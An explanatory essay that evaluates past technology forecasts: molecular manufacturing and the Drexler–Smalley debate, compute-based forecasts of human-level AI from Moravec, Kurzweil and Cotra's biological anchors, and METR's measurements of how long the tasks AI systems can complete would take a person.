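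Chipmakers also never handle atoms individually. They project a pattern onto a whole area at once, then add or remove material wherever the pattern allows, which is how they make billions of transistors so quickly. Works in Progress therefore classes chips as "bulk technology", even though their transistors are less than 100 nm across. Kurzweil, by contrast, told Congress about a growing "ability to manipulate matter and energy at ever smaller scales", without distinguishing between printing finer lines and placing single atoms.

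Merkle's plan for building diamond shows how much chemistry it takes to put specific atoms in specific places in three dimensions. Hydrogen covers the surface of diamond and keeps it from reacting. One tool would pull off two neighbouring hydrogen atoms, and another would press a pair of carbon atoms onto the exposed spot. A third would insert single carbon atoms where needed, and a fourth would put hydrogen back to stop finished parts from rearranging. An assembler would repeat such steps at millions of sites, including edges and corners where the atoms behave differently, and every step would have to leave the surface ready for the next.

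**Errors.** If each step fails with probability p, the chance of finishing n steps without an error is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to one half when n reaches 0.69/p. The table applies this formula to the error rates that MIT Technology Review gives.

| Process | Errors | Steps with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| Very good chemical synthesis | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| Ribosome making a protein | About 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 |
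| DNA copying, with error correction | About 1 in a billion | 690 million |

The assemblers that people had proposed by 1997 contained hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, with none out of place. Only DNA copying comes near that accuracy, and it relies on error checking and repair. Merkle suggested starting with something easier. For example, an arm of three million atoms would take only 3,000 steps to build from blocks of 1,000 atoms each, and a process as accurate as a ribosome would get the whole arm right about three times in four. But the machine would be made of softer material and have a cruder shape, so it might not be stiff enough for the next stage.

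Merkle wanted an assembler to copy itself in about a day. If that takes 300 million operations, each can take only about 0.3 milliseconds. In 1997, scanning probe microscopes, which move atoms with a sharp tip, took hours to arrange a few atoms.

**Machines that make machines.** Even at Merkle's target speed, making a gram of diamond (about 5 × 10²² atoms) in a day would take about 170 trillion assemblers. Zyvex Labs, a Texas company that works on atomically precise manufacturing, envisions arrays of billions of molecular machines, but a billion assemblers would make only about six millionths of a gram a day. The plan works only if assemblers make more assemblers. If their number doubled daily, one assembler would become 170 trillion in about 47 days. The largest economic claims depend on this self-copying. Works in Progress reports an estimate that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every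 building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week. The doubling time behind such claims is a design target, because nobody has a machine from which to measure it.

### Objections and replies

The chemist David Jones said that building an assembler was hopeless because single atoms are so mobile and reactive that they would combine with the air, each other, or the assembler. Merkle replied that the designs call for a vacuum or an inert gas, and that the machine controls what its tools touch, much as a person can hold a hot soldering iron by the handle without being burned.

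Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made a more serious case in 2001 that general assemblers were impossible, though he expected other kinds of nanotechnology to change the world. He argued that many neighbouring atoms influence the result of a chemical reaction, and that there is no room for enough "fingers" to control them all. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

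Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. A tool would carry one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen site, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without gripping every atom. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out making many of the materials Drexler wanted. He also said that pushing two molecules together doesn't ensure the intended reaction. Drexler said he was proposing machines that work without water and control which molecules react by positioning them, instead of relying on a solvent.

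Drexler's reply answers the claim that guided assembly is impossible, because ribosomes do it. But it doesn't show that engineers can find a set of reactions that builds a wide range of products, since ribosomes use about 20 standard building blocks and make only chains. Works in Progress compares this with the history of flight. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but aeroplanes work on different principles, and machines that flap their wings remain much less capable. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed and range of reactions that atom-by-atom manufacturing systems would achieve. The committee wanted experiments because further calculation could not settle these questions.

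Another physicist, Richard Jones, argued that heat and sticky surfaces would cause problems for rigid machines at this scale, and that engineers would do better to copy the soft machines of living cells. According to *rupturing nanotech rapture*, he accepted that advanced nanotechnology might come, but later and by other methods.

### Where atomic fabrication stands

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* counts a technology as atomically precise manufacturing only if it can be programmed to make objects large enough to see. No existing technology meets this standard, though several methods each meet part of it.

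Probe microscopes place atoms where an operator wants them. In an early demonstration, IBM scientists spelled their employer's name with 35 xenon atoms, but this worked only at four degrees above absolute zero. Speaking for the field in an early talk, Neil Jacobstein said that the debate had moved from "if" to "how" and "when", yet he called this kind of manipulation very primitive. It has since become useful. Ward and colleagues use a microscope tip to strip hydrogen from chosen spots on silicon, so that phosphorus attaches only there. In 2025 a group in Sydney reported an 11-qubit quantum processor that uses nine phosphorus atoms placed in this way. The patterns are flat, the method suits only a few elements, and a single tip draws the patterns slowly. These limits matter less for a quantum processor, which can be valuable with nine well-placed atoms, than for a car part, which needs far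 more.

Self-assembly has the opposite strengths. Molecules with matching shapes and charges bind to each other in solution, so trillions of copies form at once. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) shows a structure of about half a million atoms that formed quickly and cheaply in this way. But the builder has to encode the whole design in the parts beforehand, which limits the possible shapes and materials.

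Protein design has advanced fastest. It was the first engineering step on Drexler's route, and in 1981 nobody could do it. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and the other half went to the developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. In 2025 Baker's laboratory reported new enzymes, designed with the help of AI, that carry out a reaction with several steps. Researchers now routinely use AI to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Most of this work is meant to produce medicines and catalysts. Nobody has publicly shown the next step on Drexler's route, a protein machine that builds a stiffer and more general machine.

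### A threshold without the technology

In 1997 the finest machining was about four halvings, at five years each, from 0.3 nm, but atom-by-atom assembly was much further off. If a microscope could place ten atoms an hour, its speed had to double about 20 times to reach Merkle's rate. The error rate of ordinary chemistry had to halve about 23 times to get from one in 100 to one in a billion. A forecaster who had tracked speed and errors would not have expected an assembler by 2015.

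Size was easier to track, and governments used it to define nanotechnology. According to Works in Progress, planners of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, first described the essence of nanotechnology as working "atom by atom, to create large structures". After it started, the programme defined nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nm, which made fine powders for coatings eligible for funding. Nanotechnology has arrived by this definition, and anyone who had forecast it from feature sizes could claim success.

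Supporters of molecular manufacturing can reasonably reply that it is only late. It hasn't been shown to be physically impossible, few groups have worked on it directly, and Merkle warned in 1997 that it would take much longer if people ignored it. Works in Progress argues that the redefinition sent research money elsewhere. A technology that needs designed proteins could also hardly have arrived before scientists learned to design them well, which happened only in the past few years.

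This reply defends the claim that the technology is possible, but not the dates. The forecast "almost certainly by 2020" was wrong, and lack of funding doesn't excuse it, because predicting the date required predicting the funding. The reply also needs a time limit, or no delay could count against it. Taniguchi's chart can't provide one, because accuracy has reached the width of an atom and has almost no halvings left. A new date would have to come from records of how quickly machines place atoms or molecular blocks, how often they make mistakes, and whether any of them can make a working part for another machine.

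## From cheaper computing to forecasts of human-level AI

People who forecast human-level AI from the price of computing estimated how much computation a human brain does, then extended the trend in price-performance (the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys) to find the year when a machine would match it. The early forecasts used only this trend, but the most detailed forecast, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined three trends.

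### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job.

1. The retina processes an image of about a million points ten times a second, detecting edges and motion.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 10⁶ × 10, or 10⁹ instructions a second.
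3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips matched a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the match adds little support for his estimate.

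By his figures, computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected supercomputers to pass 10¹⁴ within about ten years, but doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He therefore estimated when the same power would cost $1,000, and put it in the 2020s. A millionfold improvement takes 20 years at the fastest of these rates and 40 at the slowest.

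Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI rose over time. In 1974 he compared switching in brains and circuits and got 10¹² operations a second, which he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach in ten years. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, got 10¹³, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and assumed a $1,000 computer. Together these changes made the target a hundred times harder, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had been falling faster than before.

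Ray Kurzweil set the threshold 200 times higher than Moravec did. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. In 2001 he calculated that a $1,000 computer would reach this level in 2023, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021). This date was as early as Moravec's despite the much higher threshold because Kurzweil assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. He predicted human-level AI itself for 2029.

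Kurzweil also extended the curve to 2049, when $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the curve would stay the same once AI systems were doing the research behind it. Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would stay on track because of their faster research. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

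### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a mind, rather than to run one as Moravec and Kurzweil had. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

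Nobody knows how much training a transformative model needs, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The research group Epoch AI gives the median and weight of each:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, up to 17 minutes of experience per example | 10³² | 15% |
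| Genome | Brain-like processing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low.

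For the three horizon anchors, Cotra assumed a network that does as much computation per second of experience as a brain. She then used results from existing networks to estimate how many examples it would need. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second if the task is choosing a word in a sentence, and could be years if the task is writing a business plan. A horizon ten times as long means training takes ten times as much computation, and Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest uncertainty in her report.

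She then projected when developers could afford the training, using three trends:

- **Algorithms.** Better methods reduce the computation needed for a fixed result. In one study of six image-recognition models, the training computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years, because researchers can optimise directly for an image test but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.
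- **Hardware.** The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall.
- **Spending.** The cost of the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, mainly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

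### How the rates add

The three trends multiply. Let S be the money spent on a training run, H the computation that a dollar buys, and A the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a starting year. The product S · H · A is the effective compute, which means the amount of computation that would give the same result with the starting year's algorithms. If the three factors double every T₁, T₂ and T₃ years, then

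S · H · A = S₀H₀A₀ · 2^(t/T₁) · 2^(t/T₂) · 2^(t/T₃)

The exponents add, so the doubling time T of the whole product is given by

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃

Each term is a number of doublings per year. With Cotra's long-run rates, and a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, or one every nine months. Getting from GPT-3 to her medium-horizon anchor takes 38 doublings, or 29 years at this pace, which gives a date of 2049. This is very close to her median, although the calculation leaves out her caps and the other anchors.

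More recent estimates are much faster. The table uses rates collected by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Trend | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 3.7 | 6.4 months | 1.89 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 7.6 months | 1.58 |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.3 | 2.6 years | 0.38 |
| All three | 14.4 | 3.1 months | 3.85 |

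If each doubling takes 3.1 months, the same 38 doublings take ten years and end in 2030. Spending and hardware together imply that computation grows 4.8-fold a year, which is close to the 4.5-fold growth Tadepalli gives for the largest training runs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rate, a doubling every five to six months from 2010 to 2024.

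Moravec and Kurzweil used only the hardware trend, which now accounts for a tenth of the doublings. Half come from companies spending more money, which is not a technical improvement.

### How long each trend can last

Spending will be the first to reach a limit, which is set by the size of the economy. The cost of a $1 billion training run could grow 300-fold before reaching a limit of one percent of US GDP, or about $300 billion. That would take about 16 years at Cotra's rate but only four and a half at 3.7-fold a year. After eight years at the faster rate, one run would cost more than the whole US economy produces in a year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise forecasts that growth in compute will probably start to slow in about four years.

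Electricity supply also limits the growth of training compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year while computations per joule double every 2.6 years, the power needed for a run of fixed length grows about 3.4-fold a year. If a run today draws 100 megawatts, one five years from now would draw nearly 50 gigawatts, about a tenth of average US electricity use. Developers can reduce the power by training for longer, but a run that lasts several years would finish with outdated chips and methods.

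Cotra capped hardware progress at a millionfold fall in price, which was generous given that Ho and colleagues expected present kinds of chip to become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. Beyond that point, cheaper chips would help less and less, because electricity would make up most of the cost.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers usually fix a level of performance and track the computation needed to reach it. The computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, and a comparison of prices for running models gives a similar rate. But Tadepalli also reports a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain over the same period and found that only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. The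 other innovations save little computation on small models and a great deal on large ones.

If that is right, the rates in the table are not independent, and adding them hides the risk that slower growth in spending could also slow algorithmic progress. If spending stops growing but algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute doubles every six months instead of every three. If only the scale-independent algorithmic gains continue, at about 9% a year, it doubles every two years. Algorithmic progress also depends on people, and OpenAI's staff has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, which can't last long either.

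### Objections and replies

**The threshold is too uncertain.** Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power needed to run a brain range from 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so scaling up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count raises the estimate a hundredfold. Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings.

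Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the forecast. This supports the median forecast but doesn't justify confidence in it. A better reply is that fast growth makes the threshold matter less. Forty-three doublings take 33 years at Cotra's pace and 11 years at the recent one, but 11 years is still a wide range for a forecast meant to give a date.

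**Hardware is necessary but not sufficient.** John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, argued in the 1970s that existing computers were already powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec countered with evidence from his own field, where programs running at a million instructions a second could follow a white line and those running at 100 million could follow a road. Speech and handwriting recognition had also improved as computers got faster. Epoch AI similarly points out that researchers proposed many of the successful neural network designs decades before they had enough computing power to make them competitive.

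Moravec's evidence shows that too little hardware held AI back, but not that enough hardware produces human-level AI. In the late 1970s he estimated that a supercomputer could reach 10¹² operations a second in about 20 years, and the largest machines of 1998 did a few times that. By 2004 a university had built one that exceeded 10¹³ for about $6 million. These machines passed thresholds that Moravec had once set for the brain, but none led to human-level AI. He could fairly say that AI researchers had no access to them, but then the relevant trend is how much AI projects can spend, which Cotra added.

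Knowing how much computing power is available does not show how to build AI. Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. We have a graph only for the first. The brain gives one data point about how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods were unlike any engineer's. He compares forecasting AI from the brain's computing power to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

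Cotra's model does include falling requirements, through the trend in algorithms, but a smooth trend can't represent the discovery of an entirely different method. The comparison with watts is also weaker than it looks. Researchers have found that the performance of neural networks improves regularly with training computation over many orders of magnitude, and no such relation exists for power consumption. This justifies using compute to measure progress, but Yudkowsky's objection to using the brain as the threshold stands, because the measured curves don't show where human-level ability lies.

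Some defenders make a more modest claim. Epoch AI describes training one huge model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when this becomes feasible could serve as a soft upper bound, since cleverer methods could arrive sooner. The blog Cold Takes adds that if computing keeps getting cheaper at the rates Cotra assumed, even some of her extreme thresholds will probably become affordable this century. That conclusion depends on the trends lasting, but not on an exact threshold.

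### The forecasts in late 2026

AI systems can now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they have not changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. By that standard, most of the forecasts have not yet been shown to be right or wrong.

| Forecast | What it dated | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 | 2020s | About right |
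| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | 2023 | Too early |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Undecided |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Undecided |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median 2050 | Undecided, probably too late |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Median 2040 | Undecided |

Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2025, does about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. That meets Moravec's threshold, if one such operation counts as one of his instructions. Kurzweil's threshold is about 180 times higher than the card's 16-bit speed, and more than 20 times higher than its speed in much cruder 4-bit arithmetic. At 1.3-fold growth a year, closing the 180-fold gap would take about 20 years.

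In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI for 2010, which would make him badly wrong. It is fairer to judge him by his own account, in which he predicts affordable hardware for 2020 or 2030.

Cotra's median can't be proved wrong before 2050, but other forecasts have shifted to much earlier dates. O'Neill and colleagues note that the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting website, went from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. In January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave AI a 10% chance of almost fully automating AI research by the end of the year. She also thought AI probably would not write from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. By the autumn, AI systems had produced results of that standard. By March, she had already called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative,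 also in Planned Obsolescence.

Astral Codex Ten traces the error in the 2020 report mainly to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model that Tom Davidson built on Cotra's. Crox found that both models had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while newer data gave 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than Cotra's long-run rates imply, probably because she expected spending to grow faster before 2025.) The assumed rate for algorithms was about 1.3-fold a year, and the newer estimate was threefold. This difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute growth, on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

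With the newer rates, Davidson's model gives 2030, and Alexander counts this in favour of the method. But the evidence for 2030 is that many forecasters now expect AI around then, and they could be wrong. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. If quite different corrections all lead to earlier dates, an earlier date is little evidence of which correction was right.

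The model's individual inputs provide a better test. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, and she correctly expected more computation to keep improving neural networks. She was wrong about algorithms, at least by the usual measures. Her lowest anchor also looks too low. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since mid-2020, it has reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 50 times the lifetime anchor, without transforming the economy. At the same pace, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in a little over two years and the medium-horizon anchor in between four and five.

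The accuracy of Moravec's hardware date is also weak evidence for his reasoning. He expected large computers to train programs on huge sets of examples, and developers to copy the results into many cheaper machines, which is roughly how AI companies now work. But he suggested that the training computer might be about 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, or 10¹⁷ operations a second. That computer could have trained GPT-3 in 12 days. If training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs now take nearly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take it more than 500 years. The best systems also run in data centres, not on $1,000 computers. Kurzweil could likewise be right about 2029, even though the hardware he expected by 2023 is still many years away.

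Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did, partly because he thought people would find a new method before the existing one succeeded. He once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened and that the existing method worked sooner than Cotra expected. The main change since 2020 is that developers let models do much more computation while answering a question. Cotra's model didn't measure this because it counted only training. Whether this change is a new method depends on the definition, so it can't settle their disagreement.

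Some later forecasters still use effective compute but no longer base the threshold on the brain. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the effective compute an automated coder requires from the length of the coding tasks that existing systems can complete. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

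## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, called the task time horizon. An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend the trend to tasks that would take a person a month or a year. This gives them a threshold that doesn't depend on the brain's computing power.

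### From timed attempts to a trend

METR gets from tasks to a doubling time in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.
2. Each AI attempts each task several times, with the same instructions as the people, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
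3. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.
4. METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is logistic. If t is the length of the task and h is the AI's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

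p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. If β is 0.6, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds by about a third.

The horizon at any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80% and a β of 0.6, this is a tenth of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds by the same formula. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the results.

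A horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

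### A shorter doubling time

In March 2025, METR's doubling time was about seven months. Later estimates are much shorter:

| Date of estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | From 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Latest update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

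The latest figure belongs to an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Part of the change came from the tasks used in the measurement. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, so the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems hadn't changed.

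Progress had also sped up on the old tasks, where the doubling time was 109 days for models released since 2024. Redwood Research estimated in August 2025 that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

One likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and developers reward its successes. It works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers can raise that share only so far, and then spending on reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the whole budget.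 The pace estimated in November is slower than METR's January figure for models since 2024, but still nearly twice as fast as the original trend.

### Running out of long tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

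The suite had too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval for Mythos Preview was nearly twice the length of the longest task. When an AI passes most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

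The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already proved sensitive to these choices. In a research note on its statistical model, METR re-scored Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the AI's record. A few failures on easy tasks had made the whole curve shallower, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Excluding the tasks published online cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

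The time humans need for a task is also uncertain. METR found that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest task lengths in such data are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. However, METR averages only successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

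The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If every task is 30% shorter than METR estimates, every horizon falls by 30% but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. One such error would arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to the most capable people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this. If true length doubled 1.2 times for every recorded doubling, a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true doubling time of 3 months.

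Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks help measure the upper end of the scale, but they are the hardest to time, since METR would have to pay several skilled people for days or weeks of work on each one.

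### When an AI could do a month's work

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. The table also starts from each end of METR's interval.

| Horizon in spring 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months | 30 months |
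| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |

Starting from a task length of 16 hours, the newest growth rate gives spring 2027 as the date when AI could complete month-long tasks, and the oldest gives spring 2028. Across all combinations of starting length and rate, the dates range from late 2026 to late 2028. Kwa and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, so even the latest of these dates is ahead of their forecast.

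The required success rate matters as much as the doubling time. With β at 0.6, reaching a 167-hour horizon at 80% success rather than 50% takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds 12 months at the newest rate and 23 at the oldest. The later date may be more relevant to a company that can't easily tell which tasks have failed.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast that tests the method over a shorter period. On 14 January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she chose a higher figure because progress might have sped up.

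By early March, METR had corrected an error in its statistical model and lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon to about 12 hours. The interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the results on individual tasks were also strong. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in March that it was no longer plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

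Later results support her revision. If the horizon was 16 hours in the spring, eight more months of growth would take it to about 75 hours at the newest rate and 35 at the oldest, both above her original median. She had extrapolated carefully but relied too much on the long-run rate. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published its 131-day doubling time. Growth from five hours at that rate would have given about 40 hours by the end of 2026, the top of her stated range.

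### Disputes about the curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. It found that growth switched from speeding up to slowing down on 6 June 2025, and concluded that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. Models have already passed the curve's ceiling. The curve typically missed the measured horizons by about five minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because it was fitted to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms.

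A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. This curve's inflection point is in June 2025, when the best horizons were around 100 minutes (OpenAI's o3 reached 94 minutes in April and Grok 4 reached 109 in July), so its ceiling is roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, though the interval for that estimate included the ceiling. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview started at 5.3 and 8.5 hours, so both lie entirely above the ceiling.

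The largest values dominated the fit and the ceiling came out too low, as in the solar forecasts that fitted a logistic curve to raw capacity. METR rejects logistic fits because it sees no slowdown in the data from which to estimate a ceiling.

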